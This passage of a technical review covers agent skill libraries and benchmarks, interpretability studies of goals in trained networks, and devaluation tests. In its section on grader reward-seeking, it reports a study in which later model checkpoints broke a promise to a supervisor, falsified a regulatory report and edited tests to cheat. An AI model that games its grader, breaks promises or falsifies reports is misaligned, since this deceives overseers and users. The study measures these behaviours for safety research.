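SELM has no operation for merging two skills. *SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes merging one of three basic operations. "Create" turns a record of an attempt into a skill, "merge" combines two similar skills into a more general one, and "improve" revises a skill after the agent has tried using it. To decide which skills to merge, the program compares two skills' names, descriptions and instructions separately, averages the three similarities, and merges the skills if the average exceeds a chosen threshold.

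Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to perform these operations. They kept a training example only if the resulting skill raised the success rate by a minimum amount. They compared each merged skill with the two originals on the tasks the originals had come from. After training, the model writes skills without access to correct answers.

The system can work in three ways. Offline, it builds a library in advance, and the agent picks a skill from it or declines to use one. Online, it writes a skill after a first attempt at a task, then repeatedly retries the same task and improves the skill. The hybrid method takes a skill from the library and refines it in the same way. The table shows success rates on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming problems:

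| Model using the skills | Method | τ²-Bench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B | No skills | 79.5% | 56.6% |
| | Offline | 81.0% | 54.7% |
| | Online | 84.8% | 59.1% |
| | Hybrid | 85.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | No skills | 83.5% | 79.7% |
| | Offline | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| | Online | 88.0% | 83.1% |
| | Hybrid | 87.0% | 82.9% |

The fixed library helped little with customer service and hurt performance on programming. Most of the benefit came from revising skills on the task itself. This is a weaker form of reuse than in Voyager, which could use a program written for one task in later ones. The extra attempts may also explain part of the gain, so a fair comparison would give an agent without skills the same number of attempts.

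Updating a library one step at a time carries another risk, since a rule that helps with current tasks may get in the way later. *SkillVine* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps every earlier version of the library. It continues updating one main version but also develops older ones in other directions, favouring those that solve tasks the main version fails. It did better than six other methods in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark, and the best final library always came from one of these side branches.

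### Training the model along with its library

SELM's library can change from one day to the next while the model that uses it stays fixed, but SkillRL changes both. Zhang and colleagues describe SkillRL as distilling past experience into a hierarchical library that develops together with the agent's policy during reinforcement learning. The skills in the prompt influence what the agent does, training on the results adjusts the model's weights, and new experience adds to the library.

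Training a model with its skill library makes it harder to tell where an ability is stored. Deleting SELM's library leaves the original model. A model trained with SkillRL may have absorbed part of a procedure into its weights, or learned to depend on instructions that the deletion removes. Removing the library after training is therefore a different test from training without one.

CODE-SHARP stores skills as reward programs, which compute how well an agent is doing at something. A Voyager program for mining stone contains the steps, whereas a reward program might only check whether the agent has obtained stone, so a policy would have to learn the steps through practice. Such a library is closer to DIAYN's pseudo-reward than to a set of instructions, because its programs are used to train the policy and need not be present when the trained policy acts.

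### What SkillsBench measured

SkillsBench tests agents on the same tasks with and without skills. The current version has 87 tasks in fields such as natural science, finance and software engineering. Most would take a human specialist more than an hour. Contributors supplied the curated skills from public repositories or their own professional experience. The rules forbid skills that contain a task's answer. Li and colleagues ran each task three times with each of 18 combinations of model and harness, and an automatic test checked whether the agent had succeeded.

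Curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7). One task required agents to identify rivers at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they often improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time. Success rose to 68.5 per cent with a skill that specified the US Geological Survey's standard method and how to do the calculation.

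Skills lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked, or led the agent to a tool that it couldn't debug. Others replaced a better approach that the model would have chosen unaided. Skills with long documentation raised scores by just 0.7 points on average, but only five tasks had such skills.

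The average gain probably overstates what an ordinary user would see, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and selected skills from the best quarter of those available. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Evidence that skills help comes almost entirely from tests with a hand-picked skill, as *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes.

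### When agents write their own

The first version of SkillsBench is the source of a widely repeated finding that self-written skills are slightly worse than none. In it, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write down relevant procedures before solving each of 84 tasks. The current version separates the two jobs. One session writes the skills without solving the task, and a new session solves it with only those skills. The table gives success rates for every combination that had to write its own:

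| Version | Model | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| First | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 32.0% | 44.5% |
| First | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| First | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 27.7% |
| First | GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| Current | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Current | GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
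| Current | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In the first version, the models lost an average of 1.3 points, mostly because of GPT-5.2. The other four lost an average of only 0.3 points. Losses in the current version range from 8.1 to 11.5 points, but the tasks and the procedure also changed, so the results don't show that newer models write worse skills.

Li and colleagues examined 12 runs to find out what had gone wrong, choosing tasks with especially large differences between conditions. In most of the Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never mentioned the self-written skills. An unopened skill can't mislead the agent, so bad instructions don't explain those failures. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took effort away from the task. On one task, the agent produced a correct file while preparing the skill but left it in a temporary folder, because it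 had been told not to solve the task directly.

Some skills contained errors presented as fact. One gave the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres, and the solver used its script without question and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading, so even this example is not clear-cut. The clearest success for a self-written skill was also misleading, because the writer had worked in the same environment as the solver and listed the exact components to fix, effectively giving it the answer.

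### Choosing from a large library

In SkillsBench, the agent usually has only a few skills to consider. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, compared small sets of helpful skills with a library of 202 and found losses of up to 21 per cent with the larger library. They attribute part of the loss to the agent selecting different skills, which they call skill shadowing, and the rest to the larger prompt.

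Song and Wei's *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) derives this figure from 38 combinations of task and model, across two models, in which every skill in the small set had raised the success rate by at least 4 points. In these cases, the large library lowered success by 21 percentage points. Skill selection accounted for 14 of them, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 26. The larger prompt accounted for 7, but the interval runs from −13 to 25, so its effect could be zero. Because the skills were known to help in these cases, the result doesn't estimate the loss in a typical library. Choosing cases by their measured gains could also exaggerate the loss if some of those gains were luck.

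Liu and colleagues describe skill shadowing as agents increasingly choosing inappropriate skills, but other evidence suggests that agents often choose none. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found that as libraries grew, agents loaded fewer skills or stopped loading them, even though the right ones were still available. Agents loaded other skills instead too rarely to explain the decline. Hiding the descriptions of irrelevant skills largely restored skill use, so the agents had not lost the ability to use skills. Asking agents to plan their skill use explicitly, with all the descriptions still visible, worked less well than narrowing the list first.

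In some settings, agents do choose the wrong skill. In *SkillCoach* (2026), adding distracting skills lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill-selection score from 98 to 78, though the model still did well at following the instructions it chose. Adding skills to a library can therefore make an agent perform worse even when the existing skills are unchanged.

Searching by similarity, as Voyager does, isn't always an improvement. Bai and colleagues compared four ways of choosing from 1,000 skills on SkillsBench. The scores are average percentages of tests passed:

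| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Put the whole library in the prompt | 17.2 | 27.4 |
| Retrieve the most similar skills | 10.4 | 21.5 |
| Graph of Skills | 18.7 | 34.4 |
| SkillDAG | 27.3 | 36.8 |

Similarity search did worse than loading every skill. It may find the skill that best matches the task but miss a second one that is also needed, such as a file converter. SkillDAG records whether one skill depends on another, is a more specialised version of it, duplicates it, works well with it or conflicts with it. The agent can search these links and add new ones as it works. Bai and colleagues ran only SkillDAG themselves and took the other three methods' scores from an earlier paper, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

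Maintenance can also keep a large library usable. *SkillOps* (2026) reports a success rate of 80.5 per cent with 2,000 skills, more than 31 points above the next-best method. The share of defective skills in its test rose from 15 to 90 per cent as the library grew, so the test mainly measures how well the system handles broken and duplicate skills. An agent can also refine the skills it retrieves. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, this combination of retrieval and refinement raised Claude Opus 4.6's success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent.

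### How much verification explains

Voyager, SELM and SkillComposer all obtained benefits from self-written skills, whereas SkillsBench did not. One possible explanation is that the first three test their skills or train the writer on tested ones, while the agents in SkillsBench had to use whatever they wrote. Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They removed parts of SELM and measured Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks:

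| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full SELM | 56.5% |
| Without meta skills | 53.1% |
| Without the graveyard | 50.4% |
| Without utility in the ranking | 49.2% |
| Without the utility score | 46.3% |
| No skills at all | 44.3% |
| Without meta skills and less frequent updates | 42.7% |
| Without validation of new versions | 42.5% |

Removing validation lowered the agent's score by 14 points, to slightly below its score with no skills, which is good evidence that unchecked changes can do harm. However, removing both the less frequent updates and the meta skills did almost as much damage, even with validation in place. Validation compares a new library with the current one, not an empty one, so a library can pass every check and still be worse than having no skills.

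What the check measures also matters. MemP, a method that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, extracts procedures only from valid attempts. On LiveCodeBench, it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 56.6 to 47.4 per cent and the larger model's from 79.7 to 66.3. The success of an attempt doesn't show that a description of it will help with the next problem. SkillComposer used a more relevant test, since its writer learned from skills that had measurably raised success rates, but its offline library also worsened programming performance. That library came from a different collection of problems, and a skill that works on one set of tasks may not transfer to another.

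A skill can also be useful without passing a test. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a single skill that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote once and never revised raised that model's SpreadsheetBench accuracy in Claude Code from 19.7 to 33.2 per cent, compared with 34.7 per cent for an expert's document. SkillComposer's online method, with no correct answers to check against, also helped the larger model when the skill writer had not received the special training. Success rose from 83.5 to 86.3 per cent on τ²-Bench and from 79.7 to 81.4 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

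SELM and SkillsBench differ in more than verification. SELM's writer learns from repeated attempts at similar tasks, while the writer in SkillsBench prepares for a task it may not solve directly. When run without a harness, SELM also puts the chosen skills into the prompt, so the agent can't overlook them. The curated skills in SkillsBench had an advantage over the self-written ones, because reviewers had dropped tasks on which skills made no difference, and the self-written skills went through no such selection.

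The ability of the model that writes the skills also matters. When Qwen3-30B-A3B used skills it had written itself through SELM, its partial-progress score on SkillsBench rose from 16.4 to 20.5 per cent. It reached 24.8 per cent with skills written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 31.3 per cent with skills written by Claude Opus 4.6. All three libraries went through the same kind of validation, which can reject bad skills but can't supply knowledge the writer lacks.

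## Evidence on goals and competences inside trained networks

A skill library stores abilities as files, so researchers can delete a skill and see what changes. In a network trained by reinforcement learning, the same weights hold the agent's abilities and whatever determines where it goes, so researchers need experiments to separate the two. They can put the agent in a setting where two goals that coincided during training lie in different directions. They can also edit the network's internal signals and see whether the agent goes somewhere else while keeping its abilities.

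### The mouse and the cheese

**Goal misgeneralisation** occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Evan Hubinger suggested in 2019 that a navigation task could cause this if a location served as a proxy for the real goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later trained networks on such a task, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these networks in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

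The network controls a mouse in a maze. It receives an image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it still. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, and reaching it earned 10 points. Heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner therefore worked almost equally well. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead, and in a few mazes it reached neither.

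These mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a single "decision square". Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with such a square and tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

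In mazes held back for testing, the prediction based on the three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors. The mouse's choice therefore depends partly on its surroundings.

The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choices even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. An efficient planner would ignore this distance, because the mouse can't walk through walls. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, much as seeing a juice pouch triggers a baby's grabbing. But a single rule that weighs distances badly could produce the same choices, so this result alone doesn't show that the network contains two separate goals.

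### Swapping the cheese signal

About halfway through the network, the signals form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was.

To test what these channels do, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, the swap should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the locations differed and in 11 per cent when they matched. The changes when the locations matched show that the channels also carry a little other information. Even if the channels encoded the cheese's location perfectly, the swap would not change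 every decision, because the new location may lie in the same direction or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway.

*ManipScope* (2026) describes a similar swap in robot manipulation, using internal representations from a run with a different instruction. The robot's predicted actions changed, but the experiment did not establish that the new actions served the other instruction's goal. The maze evidence is stronger because it includes the matched control and because Mini and colleagues show examples where the mouse travels to the substituted location.

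### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then changed one of the 32,768 activations, setting a point in channel 55, one of the cheese-tracking channels, to +5.5. They did not change the weights. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The agent still had to find its way around the walls, and it did so without further training. This suggests that the later layers contain a navigation ability that can be directed at different locations. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, supports this view. Many channels in the last convolutional layer signal a direction, such as "up" or "left". They point along the route to the cheese when it is in its training area, but often point to the corner when it is elsewhere.

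The redirection was only partial. For each target square, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of every correct step along the route. For example, two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36 = 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are typical probabilities per step, not the share of trips that reached the target.

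Placing real cheese on the target square redirected the mouse better than either edit, so the network probably has other cheese-tracking circuits that the researchers didn't find. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. The false signal may be too weak there, or the mouse's tendency to go to the corner may override it. The mouse often ignores real cheese in such places too, so a failed redirection is consistent with either explanation.

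It is also unclear whether the edit changes a goal or only information about where the goal is. A false report that the juice is in the kitchen will send a thirsty person there without changing what they want. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues suggests that the edit changes information. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding it did not increase cheese-seeking. If the vector measured the strength of a desire, one would expect an increase, unless the desire was already at its maximum.

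They also built a "top-right vector" by comparing the original maze with one whose reachable corner was higher up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The two influences can therefore be changed separately to some extent, though neither can be increased and decreased at will.

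### One set of channels for several targets

The maze network had channels that followed one particular object. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found a different arrangement in an agent with four targets. The agent had learned to collect a blue, then a green, then a red key to open doors on the way to a gem.

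In a test maze with no doors, each object was in a separate arm and the agent could go straight to the gem. It still collected the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time. The agent could still navigate after these changes, so they affected its choice of target more than its ability to reach it.

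The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. Areas the agent still had to visit had strongly negative values in these channels, and the values rose towards zero as the agent collected the objects there. Raising every value may therefore have imitated a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. When the researcher set the values in chosen areas to zero, the agent avoided those areas every time, although nothing blocked the way. It did so whichever object was there, so the signal seems to mark places to visit rather than particular objects.

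Because several targets share the same channels in this network, the results complicate Udell's version of shard theory, which treats shards as subcircuits. Zeroing activations is better evidence than adding large offsets, because zero is within their normal range, while the offsets push the network into states it would not otherwise enter. Most of the results come from a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one point in training.

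### Preferences left by earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history predicts which new objects it will pursue. They trained small networks to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and 96 learned a second goal afterwards. The researchers then put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

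To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent. The probability of choosing object A over object B is then

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If a cross has a score of 2, a ring 1 and a plus sign 0, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73 per cent of the time and over the plus sign 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required consistent choices between objects.

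Features of the first goal kept some of their value to the agents after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model that adds up the values of an object's features. Each stage of training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level, and stops there. Suppose that level is 4, all features are equally easy to learn, and every value starts at zero:

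| Training so far | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 2 more, divided between "black" and "cross". The agent would then choose a red ring over a black ring, even though its most recent goal was black. In the real networks, some features were easier to learn than others, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

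The full model used 57 fitted settings for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The experiment also used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent.

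Because both objects are in the same maze, the agent's choice between them is better evidence of what it pursues than a test with one object would be. The choice doesn't show how the network produces it, because a single internal ranking would fit the data as well as several competing units.

### Abilities that transfer to other goals

If a network's abilities are separate from its goal, parts of it should be useful for other goals. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) extracted such parts from small networks that had learned ordinary tasks.

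Each hidden unit in these networks either outputs zero or passes on its input. Fixing a unit permanently in either mode turns the network into a simpler policy. In a network with one hidden layer of d units, each unit can be fixed on, fixed off or left alone, which gives 3ᵈ sub-policies, or 59,049 for ten units. Alikhasi and Lelis turned each sub-policy into many options by running it for different numbers of steps.

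They then looked for options that would help a beginner who chooses at random. For a successful sequence of moves, they calculated the **Levin loss**, the number of steps that such a beginner should expect to need before reproducing it:

loss = length of the sequence ÷ probability of choosing it.

With three actions and a sequence of four moves, the loss is 4 × 3⁴ = 324. If an extra option covers three of the moves, the agent has four choices but needs only two decisions, and the loss falls to 4 × 4² = 64. A useless option would raise the loss to 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024. The program therefore adds options one at a time and stops when another would no longer lower the loss. It calculates the loss on training tasks other than those that supplied the options, which favours options that transfer.

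The networks had learned to cross small mazes with a single wall. Options made from parts of these networks then helped new agents in a larger maze with four rooms. When the agent and the goal were in non-adjacent rooms, only agents with these options learned an optimal policy. In one example, the options reduced the number of decisions from 39 to 10. Options made from complete policies were less effective.

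These parts came from networks trained to reach particular goals but were useful for reaching others, as one would expect of competences. However, the program selected them for that, so their usefulness doesn't show that they functioned as distinct components in the original network. Extraction also removes their context, because an extracted option can start in any state, whereas in the original network the current state determines which hidden units are on. The method has only been tried on networks small enough to examine every sub-policy.

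Networks can also learn to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has no built-in model of the game, yet the researchers could use simple classifiers to predict from its activations where it would move and which way it would later push each box. The decoded plans sometimes changed before the agent acted, for example when a route turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the agent by altering these plans.

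*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how a Sokoban network builds plans. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and removes sections that run into obstacles. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position. Editing a plan that uses this knowledge of the game changes the route, but not necessarily the objective.

### When failure hides the goal

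An agent may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate grids written as text. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more obstacles, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. This pattern suggests that the model made errors because the task was harder rather than because it pursued the goal less.

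The agent was also drawn to objects that it didn't need. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts. It made few inefficient moves overall, but 75 per cent of them went towards the key. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key. The agent collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 75.5 per cent without a key. The key may have become attractive in earlier training, which would be closer to a motive, or the model may have wrongly inferred that it would be useful, which would be closer to a mistaken belief. The agent's moves don't show which explanation is right.

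### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs while keeping its abilities roughly constant. They wanted to know whether models learn to pursue the approval of the **grader**, the automatic process that scores their answers in training. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

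A simple way to measure reward-seeking is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, though models can recognise such prompts as tests and behave accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

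The researchers therefore trained the beliefs into the model. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents about what the grader and another party preferred, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. In one version, for example, the grader wants Python lists built with a compact expression called a comprehension, while users want a loop. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only these preferences, not how any model responds to them. The measure is

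grader gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f),

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. If 80 per cent of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30 per cent of the second's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The conflict between the two parties is essential. When the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it.

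Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of the parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The way checkpoints resolved conflicts between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the four main tests.

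In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning that the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
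| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could either keep the promise or break it, and its beliefs about the grader largely determined which it did. It broke promises at nearly the same rate before this training, so the documents did not create its willingness to do so. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

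To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time, but on the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

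The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and models did not always recall those beliefs during tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that differences in recall and several other alternatives did not adequately explain the trend.

The method treats reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because a model may think about graders when coding but not in ordinary conversation. It can't determine why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Both motives would produce the same gap.

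## Whether discovered skills are motives or competences

An ant that walks north may be heading for something there, or it may only be performing a skill that a random draw selected. Four tests help to separate these cases:

- **Activation:** does the situation activate the unit, or does something else call it?
- **Choice:** does the unit change which course the agent takes, or only how well it carries out a course?
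- **Outcome:** if the outcome moves or loses its value, does the behaviour change accordingly?
- **History:** did reinforcement for reaching that outcome build the unit?

The choice test restates the definition of a motivational unit. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard covers activation, choice and history but not outcome, because it allows for simple reflexes. A baby that grabs every pouch it sees, thirsty or not, could have a subshard without pursuing juice. The outcome test is stricter because a unit passes only if it pursues a result rather than just repeating a behaviour.

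No published study appears to have run these tests directly on discovered skills, so any judgment about whether they are motives or competences is an inference from how the system works.

### Devaluation experiments on animals

The outcome test comes from research on animals. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, investigators began in the 1980s to identify habits by making a reward unattractive and watching whether the behaviour continued. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual design:

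1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenters give it pellets on their own, followed by an injection that makes it ill. A control group gets the pellets and the injection on separate days.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces pellets.

The last step delivers no pellets, so the rat can't learn from pressing that the lever now brings something unpleasant. If it presses less than the control rats, it must have connected the lever with the pellet and the pellet with its new value. Psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. If the rat presses as much as the controls, the pressing is a habit, even though the rat would refuse the pellet.

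Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had free access to one of two foods for an hour, then had ten minutes in which both actions were available but neither was rewarded. Offering two actions helps to distinguish a change of preference from a general loss of appetite. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after filling up on the flavour it had delivered than after filling up on a different one.

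Long practice tends to produce habits, but the amount of practice doesn't fully explain them. In Bouton's laboratory, rats could form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses when the lever worked throughout a long session. When it worked only during a 30-second tone, they were still goal-directed after about 1,054. They formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half the tones did, even though the total number of rewards was the same. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

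Habits also depended on the place. After extensive training in one box, rats kept pressing the lever there for devalued pellets, but in an unfamiliar box devaluation reduced their pressing again. Half an hour with an unexpected, irrelevant food before the test had the same effect. A rat that ignores devaluation in one situation may therefore still know what the lever produces. Pope and Turner expect a shard to activate most strongly in situations like those that reinforced it, and habits fit this part of their account well. Goal-directed pressing carried over to new boxes more easily than habitual pressing did.

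One animal can also show both kinds of control at once. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing the lever after devaluation but made fewer visits to the magazine where the food arrived. A single measure for the whole animal would have missed this difference. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a single action may come from a goal, a habit or both, so its source is hard to infer from behaviour alone.

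### Devaluation in a trained agent

A trained policy runs without its reward formula, so setting the formula to zero does not affect a network with frozen weights. A fair test must let the agent learn that the outcome has lost its value without practising the behaviour being tested.

*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a standard account of goal-directed and habitual control. A goal-directed system is "model-based", meaning it predicts the results of an action and evaluates them. A habitual system is "model-free" and relies on a stored value for the action itself.

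Suppose an ant has one skill that leads to a charging pad in the north, worth 5 points, and another that leads to a pad in the east, worth 3. The northern pad then breaks and is worth nothing. A planner that uses DADS's skill dynamics still predicts that the first skill leads north, but the updated reward function gives that destination no value, so the planner picks the eastern skill at once. A model-free controller has only the stored values 5 and 3, so it keeps picking the northern skill. If each failed trip lowered the stored value by 10 per cent, the controller would switch after five trips, when the value fell to 5 × 0.9⁵ = 2.95, but it would never switch in a test without feedback.

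The northern skill is the same in both agents, so the whole agent's sensitivity to devaluation is not evidence that the skill is sensitive too.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment for machines but have not run it. They define an ability as what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition as what it does when its abilities are intact. In their design, one copy of an agent trains briefly on a task and an identical copy trains much longer. The researchers then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback.

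Because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, behaviour alone would not settle why it ignores devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber would also test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome, and would silence the internal pathway from cue to response where they could identify one. They compare two explanations:

| Explanation | When the agent ignores devaluation | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
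|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief and long training alike | Impaired | Still ignores devaluation |
| Excess habit | Only after long training | Intact | Responds to devaluation |

Language models pose a further difficulty because their training text describes how people and animals respond to such experiments. Schulz and Scheuber therefore suggest a "told copy", an untrained copy that receives the training history as text. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the result could come from reading a description. If it behaves differently, and a separate task shows that it can use such descriptions, the training must have contributed something.

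A failure to change course may also reflect limited ability, as in the grid tests by Arghal and colleagues. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by estimating a model's abilities from subtasks, then measuring how fully the model applies them to its goal. Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed, and the measure differed from ordinary task performance.

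Another approach keeps the task fixed and changes only the consequence of succeeding. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a model does the same essay, abstract or translation task under two prompts that give different consequences for success, such as different numbers of lives saved. Judges compare the work without knowing these consequences. One could apply this design to a skill library by changing the value of a skill's result but not its instructions.

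### Skills that a code selects

DIAYN's skills fail the activation test because the algorithm selects them at random. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025), which relates such methods to psychological theories of motivation, distinguishes seeking opportunities to use a particular skill from being motivated by noticing that a skill is in use. DIAYN's pseudo-reward resembles the second, because it is high whenever an observer can tell which skill is running. If that counts as a drive, it is a drive to use skills recognisably, with no preference for any particular skill, such as walking north.

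Having no outside caller isn't enough to pass the test either. In *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), a trained agent could escape through a left or right exit. During the first few steps, random noise in an internal variable, also called z, determined which exit it took. No separate program chose the exit, but nothing in the surroundings favoured either one.

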